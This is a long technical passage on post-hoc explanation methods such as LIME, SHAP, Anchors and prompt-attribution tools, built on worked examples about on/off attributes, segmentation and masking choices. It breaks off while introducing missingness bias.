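# Binary, input-derived attributes in post-hoc explanation methods, and what they cannot explain

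## Explaining a prediction in terms the model does not use

Post-hoc explanation methods in machine learning explain the outputs of trained models that people can't interpret directly. A model may be good at sorting photographs, scoring loan applications or flagging a disease, but its parameters are thousands or millions of numbers without individual meaning. A post-hoc method leaves the trained model unchanged and computes a short explanation of one output. The explanation is usually a list of properties of the case, each with a number showing how far it raised or lowered the output.

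People ask for such accounts for different reasons. An applicant wants to know which fact about her led a bank's model to reject her loan. A developer wants to know why a model that passed its tests fails in use. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, which introduced the popular explanation method LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) describe a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. A model trained on such data can score well but be worthless for new patients. They argue that this fault is hard to find by reading the raw records but easy to spot when an explanation lists "patient ID" among its reasons.

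The explanation exposes the fault only because readers understand "patient ID" and know that a file number cannot cause illness. If the list had shown "input 4,017" instead, the fault would probably have gone unnoticed.

### Why the terms have to change

The university textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) describes three barriers to transparency. First, a company may hide how its model makes decisions. Second, people outside the field may lack the training to read code. Third, a model's inner workings may not match the scale at which people reason, so someone who looks at the weights is unlikely to find meaning in them. Disclosure removes the first barrier and education removes the second, but neither does much about the third.

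A colour image of 400 by 400 pixels reaches the model as 480,000 numbers, three for each pixel. If a method gave each number an exact weight for its part in the output, the list would be too long to read. Ribeiro and colleagues think that even hundreds of contributing features are more than a user can take in. Cutting the list down to ten pixels would not help much either, because a pixel in the same position can show a roof in one photograph and a dirt road in the next, so a weight attached to that position tells the reader very little. Text poses a similar problem, because many models receive each word as a word embedding, a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text, and a single number in that list rarely corresponds to anything a person could name.

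Ribeiro and colleagues therefore conclude that an explanation may have to use different variables from the model. They propose using the presence or absence of particular words for text, and of super-pixels for images. A super-pixel is a connected patch of similar pixels treated as one unit.

The problem is often milder with tabular data. If a model predicts flu from sneezing, headache and fatigue, its inputs are already things a doctor talks about, so an explanation can use them directly.

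### Inputs, attributes and surrogates

The *raw input*, x, is the pixels, text or table row that the model receives. The *black-box model*, f, is the trained model being explained. An explanation method can run f on inputs and observe the outputs, but doesn't need access to its internals. For a classifier, f(x) is typically the probability that x belongs to a given class. An *attribute*, a, is a property used to explain the prediction to a person. A case usually has several attributes, a₁ to aₖ.

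The literature has no standard term for attributes. Ribeiro and colleagues use the term "interpretable representation", while Lundberg and Lee call them "simplified inputs" in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the SHAP method. *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (2018) describes them as a second set of features, assumed to be more interpretable than the input. This is an assumption because whoever builds the explanation picks the attributes.

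An explanation then takes the form of a second model, which Lundberg and Lee define as any interpretable approximation of the original one. The usual name for it is the *surrogate*, g. It takes attributes where f takes the raw input, and it is most often linear:

g(a) = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

In an example with invented numbers, a patient sneezes, has a headache and reports no fatigue, and f returns a flu probability of 0.80. A surrogate with b = 0.35 and weights of 0.30 for sneezing, 0.25 for headache and −0.10 for the absence of fatigue gives the same 0.80. From these weights, a doctor can see that the two symptoms count towards flu and the absence of fatigue counts against it. The *attribution* of an attribute is the number that an explanation assigns to it as its contribution to the prediction.

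Mucsányi and colleagues point out that in a linear surrogate, the product wᵢaᵢ measures what an attribute adds to a particular prediction, while the weight wᵢ alone measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the attribute. When an on/off attribute is on, aᵢ equals 1 and the two numbers are the same. They differ for a graded attribute such as body temperature, so anyone who explains with graded attributes has to choose which number to report.

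The *fidelity* of an explanation is how closely g reproduces the outputs of f. A surrogate simple enough to read usually cannot match a complex model everywhere, so Ribeiro and colleagues ask for local fidelity, which means that g should behave as f does near the case. Matching f only at the case itself is not enough, because if b is 0.80 and every weight is zero, g equals f(x) exactly for the flu patient but explains nothing. To be informative, the weights must be fitted to neighbouring cases, in which the patient does not sneeze or has no headache, and this requires the output of f for those cases too.

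High fidelity also does not guarantee that an explanation identifies the true cause of the output, a property Mucsányi and colleagues call soundness. A surrogate can match f by using an attribute that only correlates with whatever f responds to.

### Derived, and binary

Post-hoc methods commonly require attributes to be derived from the input and to be binary. These two restrictions are easy to confuse because the standard example, the super-pixel, satisfies both. In the background section of *Contextual Explanation Networks*, Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017) write that the post-hoc literature assumes attributes are "derived from" the input and are "often binary". They cite Lundberg and Lee, whose definition of an additive explanation admits only variables with the values 0 and 1. They treat derivation as the general rule and binary values as a frequent practice, which seems about right.

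The first assumption is that some rule T computes the attributes from the raw input, so a = T(x). The second is that each attribute aᵢ is either 0 or 1. Neither assumption implies the other.

Two cases with the same raw input x must have the same derived attributes, since the same rule applied to the same pixels gives the same result. So if two households could appear in the same photograph and still answer a question differently, the answer is a *separately recorded attribute*. It comes from a source other than x, and x may or may not contain enough information to recover it. For example, a picture taken from above can show a thatched roof, but not that a tap runs dry every other week.

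Attributes with the same name can be separately recorded or derived from the input, depending on how their values were obtained. "Thatched roof" is separately recorded if an interviewer wrote it down at the door, and derived if a second program guessed it from the photograph. The photograph alone determines that guess, even though the guess may be wrong about the house.

Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of attribute:

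| | Two values | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| **Derived from the raw input** | A super-pixel indicator: "region 3 is present" | The mean brightness of the photograph |
| **Recorded separately** | A yes/no survey answer: "the household has electricity" | A laboratory value, such as a blood count, beside a prediction made from an X-ray |

An analyst can switch a super-pixel off by painting the patch grey and then query f again. Mean brightness also comes from the pixels, but it has no natural "off" value, because setting it to zero gives a black photograph rather than a photograph without the attribute. The survey answer is binary, but no obvious operation on a photograph changes it from yes to no. The blood count is not binary, and no obvious operation on a photograph changes it either.

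Categories with more than two values do not fit the table well. If a roof can be thatch, iron or tile, an analyst can split the category into three yes/no attributes, but these depend on one another, so switching "thatch" off without switching another material on describes a house with no roof. Grouping households into villages can also turn a binary attribute into a graded one, as when "has walls of unburnt brick" becomes the proportion of houses with such walls.

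Al-Shedivat and colleagues propose to drop the requirement of derivation. They consider a more general setting in which inputs and attributes are "not necessarily derived from each other", and they ask only that the attributes be high-level, meaningful variables, for example categorical ones. Al-Shedivat and colleagues had put it more strongly in an earlier revision, which allows the two to be arbitrary "non-derivative modalities" of the data, a modality being a kind of data such as images or text. The milder wording, which Al-Shedivat and colleagues kept when the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2020, fits their work better, because it leaves derived attributes in as a special case. Some of their own examples are of that kind: they explain the rating of a film review through topics that a separate program computes from the review's text. (Their notation differs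 from the one used here. They write c for the raw input and x for the attributes.)

### The satellite photograph and the survey

Al-Shedivat and colleagues open their paper with a much harder example than film reviews. The task is to classify clusters of households in Uganda as poor or not poor, using data and methods that go back to a 2016 study in *Science* by Neal Jean and colleagues. Each cluster has a collection of 400 by 400 pixel satellite images and 65 categorical variables from a living standards survey. The paper's examples of these variables include a roof of thatch or straw, walls of unburnt brick, water from a public tap, an unreliable water supply, and electricity in the house.

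"Contextual Explanation Networks" suggests that a person making this prediction would weight the survey answers and explain the prediction by the answers with the most weight. After looking at the image, the person might choose somewhat different weights for a town than for the countryside. The paper's networks likewise use the image to set the weights on the survey answers, so they need both as input.

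Suppose the model already exists and takes only a photograph x, from which it returns a poverty score f(x). An analyst in a ministry has the survey answers a for the same households and wants to explain the score in terms of those answers. This is sensible, because a ministry can repair a water supply or extend a power line, but it can do little if it only knows that a greyish patch in the upper left of the photograph raised the score. Somebody would still have to guess whether the patch mattered because of its roofs, its road or its bare ground.

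In the notation above, the analyst is looking for a surrogate g, specific to the photograph x, with

g(a) = f(x)

at the household in question and a good match in its neighbourhood. On paper this looks just like the flu example. The difference comes out when the analyst tries to build the neighbourhood. To learn what electricity contributes, she would change the answer from yes to no and read off the new output of f. But f does not take survey answers. The photograph on file stays the same, so the score stays the same, and she has no rule for producing the photograph that this household would have had without electricity.

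In one sense, electricity contributes nothing to the score, because f never received the survey answer. But places with electricity probably look different from above, and the scores may closely track the answers across hundreds of households. The question "why did this household get a high poverty score?" can therefore mean at least two things. It can mean what in the photograph the model responded to, or which facts about households go together with high scores. Survey answers are well suited to the second question, but they bear on the first only if something links them to the pixels.

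The analyst also has a lot of freedom in choosing what a contains. In a footnote to the earlier revision, Al-Shedivat and colleagues warn that the choice of interpretable features is often arbitrary and may significantly affect a post-hoc explanation. The photograph limits the choice of super-pixels, but a questionnaire can include questions about almost anything.

The two assumptions, that attributes are binary and that they are derived from the input, limit explanations in different ways. Formulas, small worked examples and published experiments can show each limit separately. Some methods drop the first assumption, some drop the second and some drop both. The satellite case is the hardest test of whether these methods still explain the analyst's original model.

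## How LIME and SHAP explain with on/off features

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) both depend on switching features off and scoring the result. When the features are super-pixels, this means painting over a region of the image and running the model f on the changed image. The two methods differ mainly in how they turn the scores into one number per region. The ministry's analyst could not do the same with survey answers, having no rule for turning a changed answer into a changed photograph.

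### LIME step by step

LIME first divides the raw input into M parts, which are super-pixels in a photograph and distinct words in a text. It then draws random masks. Each mask z is a row of M zeros and ones, where 1 keeps a part and 0 switches it off, so the mask of all ones represents the original input. Ribeiro and colleagues first draw the number of parts to keep and then which ones. The standard image software instead keeps each part independently with probability 1/2, as described in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, a mathematical analysis of LIME by Garreau and Mardaoui (2021).

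Next, the mapping function h_x turns each mask back into an input for f. For a photograph, it leaves the regions marked 1 as they are and fills the regions marked 0 with a replacement value, by default the region's mean colour. The mapping is specific to x because each photograph is divided into its own regions. LIME runs f on every h_x(z) and stores the output with the mask.

Take an invented photograph with three regions, for which f returns these probabilities:

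| Regions left on | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of f | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Region 3 never changes the probability. Regions 1 and 2 each raise it, and together they raise it by more than the sum of their separate effects. With three regions there are only eight masks, so an analyst can try them all. The photographs in one of Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments averaged about 60 regions, which allows more than 10¹⁸ masks, and the software samples 1,000 of them by default.

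A photograph with most of its regions painted over is poor evidence of how f behaves near x, so LIME weights each sample by its closeness to the original:

π_x(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)

Here D is a distance between the sample and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The image software measures D between the masks, so the weight depends only on how many regions are off. For three regions and the default σ, the weight is 1 for the untouched photograph, 0.76 with one region off, 0.24 with two off and 0.0003 with all three off.

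The last step is to fit the surrogate g. Ribeiro and colleagues write the task as a minimisation over all surrogates of the permitted kind:

minimise L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ_z π_x(z) · (f(h_x(z)) − g(z))²

The term L adds up the squared differences between model and surrogate, with close samples counting most. The term Ω penalises complexity. In the paper, it is infinite for any linear surrogate with more than K nonzero weights, which rules out long explanations. Trying every set of K attributes would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select K attributes with a lasso, a regression whose penalty pushes weak weights to exactly zero, and then refit their weights by least squares. The default image software skips this selection and fits a weight for every region. Users usually look at the five regions with the largest positive weights.

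Even a short list of words can reveal a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. For one message, the explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

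### The additive form

Lundberg and Lee noticed that several older methods produce explanations of the same form as LIME's. Their Definition 1 covers every method whose surrogate is a linear function of on/off variables:

g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ, where each zᵢ is 0 or 1

They call these methods additive feature attribution methods. φ₀ is the surrogate's output with everything off, and φᵢ is the attribution of part i. In all of them, 1 means that a part keeps its original value or stays in the model. The meaning of 0 varies among the six earlier methods that Lundberg and Lee place in the class:

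| Method | What "off" means |
|---|---|
| LIME | A region takes the average colour of neighbouring pixels; a word gets a count of zero |
| DeepLIFT, which traces contributions backwards through a neural network | The input takes a reference value that the user considers uninformative |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation, which also works backwards through the network | The input takes the value zero |
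| Shapley regression values | The analyst retrains the model without the input |
| Shapley sampling values | The method averages the output over values from the training data |
| Quantitative Input Influence | Nearly the same averaging, with a separate draw for each absent input |

Lundberg and Lee propose three properties that the attributions from a method of this form should have. *Local accuracy* requires g to equal f for the original input, so that φ₀ and the attributions add up to f(x). *Missingness* requires an attribution of zero for any part that the original input lacks. *Consistency* requires that if a part contributes at least as much in model B as in model A, whatever other parts are on, its attribution is at least as high in B as in A.

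For a given mapping function, only one set of attributions has all three properties:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of parts that excludes i, |S| is the number of parts in S, and f(S) is the model's output with only the parts in S on. These are the Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

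The fraction in the formula averages over all the orders in which the parts can be switched on one at a time, starting with everything off. The Shapley value of part i is the average rise in the output when part i comes on. In the three-region photograph, region 1 comes on before region 2 in half of the orders and adds 0.4 (from 0.1 to 0.5). In the other half, it comes on after region 2 and adds 0.7 (from 0.2 to 0.9). Its Shapley value is therefore 0.55. Region 2 adds 0.1 or 0.4, equally often, so its value is 0.25, and region 3 gets 0. These three values and φ₀ = 0.1 add up to 0.9, the output for the whole photograph.

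### Shapley values by regression

The Shapley formula calls for the output at all 2^M masks. Lundberg and Lee's *Kernel SHAP* estimates the same values from a sample of masks with LIME's regression. It drops the penalty Ω and replaces LIME's closeness weights with the *Shapley kernel*:

π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z|) · |z| · (M − |z|) ]

|z| is the number of parts that are on, and C(M, |z|) is the number of masks with that many parts on. The weight is infinite when everything is on or everything is off, which forces the surrogate to match f exactly at both ends. In the three-region example, the other six masks all have a weight of 1/3. With 15 parts, a mask with a single part on has a weight of 0.067, as does a mask with a single part off, while a mask with seven parts on has a weight of only 0.00004.

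The two kernels measure closeness differently. LIME gives less weight to a photograph as more of its parts are switched off, so an almost blank one hardly counts. Kernel SHAP gives an almost blank photograph as much weight as an almost complete one. Its attributions therefore describe the whole range from blank to complete, so "local" is a slightly loose description of them.

The choice of kernel changes the attributions. With LIME's default weights and all eight masks, ignoring the software's small penalty on large coefficients, they are about 0.63, 0.33 and 0.002. Regions 1 and 2 score higher than under SHAP because most of the weight falls on masks that keep the other region on, and each region has a larger effect when the other is on. Region 3 gets a small positive attribution although it never affects the output. The surrogate gives 0.88 for the full photograph instead of 0.9, so LIME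 also violates local accuracy here.

The uniqueness result holds only after someone has decided what "off" means, so it does not make Shapley values the one correct explanation. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) demonstrates the problem with a toy model that recommends applicants to a moving company. The model recommends every man and does not use how well applicants lift. In the invented population, 50% of applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't.

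For a man who lifts well, the output is 1, while the population average is 0.9. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, fills in an absent attribute with values from applicants who match on the known ones. Every good lifter in this population is a man, so knowing that an applicant lifts well is enough to predict a recommendation. SHAP therefore gives 0.05 to each attribute. Kernel SHAP ignores that correlation when it fills in absent values, so it gives 0.10 to being male and 0 to lifting. The IME method treats all possible values as equally likely and gives 0.50 to being male and 0 to lifting.

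All three results are exact Shapley values. The 0.05 for lifting is misleading as a measure of what the model uses, but reasonable as a guide to which facts help predict its output. The ministry's electricity answer had the same ambiguity, which occurs here even though lifting is an input to the model.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) generalise the point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and they want authors who publish attributions to report what "absent" meant.

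### The error that additivity causes

The Shapley surrogate matches f exactly for the complete photograph and the blank one. But with only region 1 on, it gives 0.1 + 0.55 = 0.65, while the model gives 0.5. With only region 2 on, it gives 0.35, while the model gives 0.2.

It would be easy to blame the on/off format for this, but the following formula uses the same on/off variables and reproduces all eight outputs exactly:

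f(h_x(z)) = 0.1 + 0.4z₁ + 0.1z₂ + 0.3z₁z₂

The error comes from additivity. The last term contributes 0.3 only when both regions are on, and a surrogate with one term per region cannot represent this interaction. The Shapley values split the 0.3 equally, so the surrogate adds an extra 0.15 for each region that is on, even when the other is off. No additive surrogate fits all eight outputs, so changing the three attributions cannot remove the error.

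An *interaction score* corrects the additivity error by measuring the effect that a set of parts has only in combination. In the example, regions 1 and 2 have an interaction score of 0.3. A surrogate with a product term for every set of parts can reproduce any function of on/off variables, which eliminates the additivity error. Interaction scores cannot explain the effect of a property that the masks never vary, such as the sepia tone of a whole photograph.

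Sixty regions have 1,770 possible two-way interactions and 34,220 three-way interactions, too many to estimate without heavy computation and far too many to read. Interaction indices such as Faith-Shap and Shapley-Taylor therefore limit the size of the sets they consider, but they still enumerate every set up to that limit. According to *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), general frameworks of this kind could handle only about 20 inputs.

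The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" illustrates what an additive score misses. Additive methods give both "never" and "fails" positive scores for sentiment, which baffles a reader who looks at the words one by one. The positive meaning comes from the two words together, and masking "never" alone turns the predicted sentiment negative.

### What LIME converges to

LIME samples its masks at random, so two runs on the same photograph can return different weights. *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of LIME variants by Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), lists this instability among five recurring problems. Garreau and Mardaoui ask whether the weights converge as the number of samples grows, and if so, to what values.

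They prove that the weights settle for any model with bounded outputs, but the number of samples that guarantees this is enormous. It grows with the seventh power of the number of regions and contains a factor of e^(4/ν²), where ν is the software's width setting (σ² = 2ν² in the kernel above). At the default ν of 0.25, that factor alone is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee that the usual 1,000 are.

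The limit has a simple form when the kernel is so wide that all masks count equally. The weight of region j is then

βⱼ = 2 · (average output with region j on − average output over all masks)

For region 1 of the example, the two averages are 0.7 and 0.425, which gives a weight of 0.55. Region 2 gets 0.25 and region 3 gets 0. These weights equal the Shapley values, but the LIME surrogate differs from the Shapley surrogate because its constant term is 0.025 instead of 0.1. It gives 0.825 for the full photograph and misses all eight outputs by 0.075, whereas the Shapley surrogate gets four exactly right and misses the other four by 0.15. The LIME surrogate therefore has half the total squared error.

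The weights agree only because no more than two regions interact. Garreau and Mardaoui also study a model that returns 1 if every pixel of a given shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape lies inside one super-pixel and the replacement colour is black, that super-pixel gets a weight of 1 and all others get 0. When the shape spans p super-pixels, each of them gets roughly 1/2^(p−1) under a wide kernel.

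Garreau and Mardaoui find this sensible because only the relevant regions receive weight. But the total weight also shrinks as the number of relevant regions grows. With three regions, LIME gives each a weight of 1/4, compared with 1/3 under Shapley values. With ten, LIME gives each about 0.002, compared with 0.1. An object that the segmentation cuts into ten pieces can therefore nearly disappear from a LIME explanation.

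For a model that is linear in the pixels, LIME's weight for region j in the limit is the sum, over the region's pixels, of the model's coefficient times the difference between the pixel's value and its replacement. This connects LIME to *integrated gradients*, a method that fades the replacement image into the original, averages the model's gradient along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's total change. If f is smooth enough to approximate linearly, summing the integrated gradients within each region should roughly reproduce LIME's weights.

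Garreau and Mardaoui tested this by comparing the top five regions from each method. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on either. On CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs, the index was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for a network with 12 layers. On larger photographs, it was 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, against about 0.05 for a random choice. An index of 0.35 means the lists share two or three regions out of five.

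Integrated gradients uses every stage of the fade from the baseline image to the original, while LIME uses only regions that are fully on or fully off. The close agreement on small networks suggests that using on/off masks instead of a gradual change makes little difference to the explanation there. On large networks the two methods often disagree about which regions matter, and Garreau and Mardaoui do not test which is right. The link between the methods does not hold for models such as random forests, whose output changes in jumps and whose gradient is zero almost everywhere.

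### Rules and trees

Some methods drop the weighted sum but keep yes/no attributes. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a rule called an anchor. An anchor is a set of conditions that, when met, keep the model's prediction the same with high probability, even if the rest of the input changes.

Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" whenever f reaches 0.8 in the three-region photograph. If region 1 stays on and the other regions vary at random, the output is "yes" half the time. If regions 1 and 2 both stay on, it is always "yes", so "regions 1 and 2 are present" is an anchor. Because a rule can require both regions at once, it can capture the interaction that the additive surrogate could not represent. In a user study, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people with anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely, and with less effort,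 than people with linear explanations.

A rule also discards information. This anchor does not distinguish an output of 0.81 from one of 0.99, or show that region 1 matters more than region 2. Anchors also requires numerical columns to be divided into ranges, which the Alan Turing Institute lists as a limitation because the ranges can hide nuances and create arbitrary thresholds.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduced LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations), which is more flexible with numbers. LORE uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and selects candidates, to generate records similar to the one being explained. The black-box model classifies these records, and LORE fits a small decision tree to the classifications. The original record's path through the tree becomes the explanation, for instance "income at most 30,000 and debt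 above 5,000, therefore refuse". LORE also returns counterfactual rules, which describe changes that would reverse the decision, such as raising income above 30,000.

*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) points out that LORE's decision tree can split on continuous features. LORE finds its thresholds while fitting the tree, so its on/off attributes are not a fixed list like LIME's super-pixels. But every test still has two outcomes. Applicants with incomes of 3,000 and 29,900 satisfy the same condition, and the rule does not show whether the model treats them differently.

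### Switching parts of a prompt on and off

Researchers now use the same format to explain large language models. The raw input is a prompt, and its parts are words, sentences or whole documents. Since the output is text, they usually turn it into a number by measuring how probable the model's original response is after they change the prompt.

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) essentially applies LIME to prompts. It keeps each part of the context with probability 0.5, records the log-probability of the response, and fits a lasso to predict that value from the masks. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) extends ContextCite and three other methods to tell apart what a model took from the prompt and what it had already learned in training, but leaves ContextCite's binary masks unchanged.

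SPEX (Spectral Explainer) adds interactions by modeling the output as a weighted sum with one term for each possible set of parts. Each term's sign depends on whether an odd or even number of the parts in its set is on. Kang and colleagues assume that only a few of these terms are large. They choose the masks using an error-correcting code, a technique from telecommunications, so that they can decode the important sets from the outputs without testing every combination. SPEX handles about 1,000 parts and reproduces the outputs of language models up to 20% better than additive methods.

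SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for a prompt with 100 parts and interactions among up to five of them. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut that number by a factor of about ten with *ProxySPEX*. They observe that a large interaction usually comes with large interactions among subsets of the same parts. Gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each corrects the errors of those before it, learn such patterns well from few examples. ProxySPEX fits these trees to masked prompts and then extracts the interactions from them. As the number of masks grows, ProxySPEX keeps improving after a lasso without interactions has stopped.

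Butler and colleagues also report that SHAP often does much worse than the lasso, with an R² below zero. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, and a negative value is worse than always predicting the average output. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SHAP because they measure fit on random masks, which is where the lasso minimises its error, whereas Shapley values must exactly match the model's output on the complete and empty prompts. In the three-region example, R² is 0.94 for the wide-kernel LIME surrogate and 0.88 for the Shapley surrogate, although both have the same three weights.

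When a prompt has only a few parts, Shapley values can be computed exactly, without sampling. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) does this for five components of the instructions that steer a language-model agent, using all 32 combinations. In 183 cases, a component helped more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one, so repeatedly adding whichever component looks best is an unreliable way to choose a set.

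In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) return to a simpler quantity, the model's output after deleting a single token (a word or piece of a word). In the three-region photograph, deleting region 1 lowers the output by 0.7, deleting region 2 lowers it by 0.4, and deleting region 3 changes nothing. The two drops add up to 1.1, more than the original output, because both include the interaction between regions 1 and 2.

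Computing the effect of deleting each token directly takes one model run per token, which requires a lot of compute for long prompts. Liaw and colleagues estimate all these effects with a number of runs that depends on the desired accuracy, not on the prompt's length. Their guarantee assumes that the higher-order terms in the model's response to such changes shrink quickly, which they checked on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The algorithm partly reduces the influence of tokens, using weights between 0 and 1, and differentiates through the model, so unlike LIME it needs access to the model's internals. It uses these graded weights only for the computation, and still estimates the output with one token switched off completely.

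## Cutting the input into parts and removing them

A mask of zeros and ones has meaning only once someone has decided how to divide the input into parts and what the model receives in place of a part marked zero. The mapping function h_x encodes both decisions. Changing either one can change the attributions, even if the model and the input stay the same.

### How the cut changes the explanation

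Suppose the software had treated regions 1 and 2 of the three-region photograph as a single region. The model f would then return 0.9 whenever the merged region is on and 0.1 whenever it is off, so the surrogate 0.1 + 0.8z would fit every mask exactly. Merging the regions removes the additivity error, but it also hides that region 1 alone affects the output much more than region 2 alone. A coarse segmentation makes high fidelity easy to reach, so fidelity is a poor guide to choosing a segmentation.

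LIME splits text into words at the spaces. Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, point out that this discards word order and the information in words that occur together. They suggest adding groups of neighbouring words as units. If "never fails" were one unit, an additive method could give the whole phrase a positive score, and readers wouldn't have to interpret a separate score for "fails". But someone has to choose the phrases before the explanation is generated.

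LIME uses a super-pixel algorithm to divide photographs into parts, because they have no spaces to split at as text does. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compares four such algorithms.

*Quick-Shift*, LIME's default, treats each pixel as a point with a position and a colour. It links each point to a nearby point where similar pixels are denser, and all pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form a region. The *Felzenszwalb* algorithm starts with every pixel as its own segment and merges neighbouring segments when the difference across their border is small compared with the differences inside them. Users can't directly control the number or size of the regions with either algorithm, and Felzenszwalb regions vary especially widely in size and shape.

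*SLIC* (Simple Linear Iterative Clustering) does give that control. The user asks for k regions, and SLIC places k centres on a regular grid with a spacing of S = √(N/k), where N is the number of pixels. For a 400 by 400 photograph and 100 regions, the centres are 40 pixels apart. Each pixel joins the nearest centre according to the distance

D = √( d_c² + (d_s/S)² · m² )

where d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance on the image and m is a setting for compactness. SLIC then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels and repeats the assignment. With a small m, regions follow colour and can have ragged shapes. With a large m, they approach equal squares, even where that means cutting through an object.

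*Compact-Watershed* treats the image as a landscape in which sharp changes of brightness are ridges. It floods this landscape from a set of starting points, and each basin that fills becomes a region. A penalty on distance from the starting point keeps the regions compact.

Schallner and colleagues tested the four algorithms on microscope images of blood cells. They trained a ResNet50, a common image network, to detect malaria, and it reached 96% accuracy on test images. They then took 100 images of infected cells with a single visible sign of the parasite, of which the network classified 85 correctly. For each of these, they marked the relevant area by hand and measured its overlap with the top region in LIME's explanation, again using the Jaccard index but computing it on areas.

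| Algorithm | Mean agreement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quick-Shift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quick-Shift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The gap between 0.52 and 0.98 is partly due to tuning. Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm to maximise this same score, and only the first row shows an algorithm without that tuning. The tuned algorithms score between 0.86 and 0.98. For someone who runs LIME with its default settings, the most useful lesson is probably that those settings can be bad for a given kind of image.

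The score measures agreement with a person, not fidelity to the network. If the network had relied on a stain at the edge of the slide, a correct explanation would have scored badly. The ranking may also not hold for other images. A malaria parasite is small and compact, which suits an algorithm that produces small, even regions, and Schallner and colleagues expect Felzenszwalb to do better on large, uneven features. They dropped a planned second test on tobacco plants when their classifier scored only 50% on the test images.

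### What replaces a missing region

LIME can delete a word from a text because text classifiers usually accept shorter inputs. Most image models need a value for every pixel, so to remove a region LIME has to replace its pixels with other values.

Sokol and Flach show how much depends on the paint. They divided a photograph of a husky into 11 super-pixels, covered all but one of them, and recorded the probability that a classifier gave to "Eskimo dog":

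| What covers the ten regions | Probability of "Eskimo dog" |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original photograph) | 84% |
| The mean colour of each region | 78% |
| A different random colour for each region | 56% |
| Black | 15% |

Mean-colour filling, LIME's default, removes almost nothing here. Switching off ten regions together lowers the probability by six percentage points, so an explanation has very little to divide among them. This seems to have two causes. First, a region with a nearly uniform colour looks much the same after filling, and the whole picture becomes a blurred mosaic of the original. Second, neighbouring regions get slightly different colours, so their borders stay visible. The algorithm placed these borders along the edges of objects, so the outline of the dog survives. Random colours destroy the mosaic but keep the borders, whereas black removes every border between two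 covered regions.

One photograph might not be representative, so Sokol and Flach repeated the test on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers. They cut each photograph into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 regions with SLIC and tried 11 ways of colouring the covered regions. For each number of covered regions, from none to all, they drew 100 random patterns and measured how much the probability of the original class changed. Mean-colour filling changed the probability least. The other ten methods gave almost the same results as each other, whether the colour was black, white, pink or random. The gap between mean-colour filling and the other methods widened as the regions got smaller, because small regions are more uniform in colour.

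Sokol and Flach use this result to question a famous example. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and LIME's explanation highlighted the snow. Sokol and Flach object that the mean colour of a snowy region is off-white, so the filled region still looks like snow and LIME could hardly measure the effect of removing it. This is a good reason to distrust the method. But a filling that still looks like snow should make a reliance on snow harder to find, so the greater danger is that LIME misses a background bias in some other photograph.

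### Missingness bias

A large fall in probability can occur because the model has lost information about the dog or because the black patches have pushed it towards some other class. The husky test can't separate these two causes, so it doesn't show that everyone should use black.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, show that the second cause is common. They use the term *missingness bias* for errors that come from the filling itself. Their main experiments compare two networks of similar size on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the whole image, while ViT-S is a vision transformer, which works on a set of patches.

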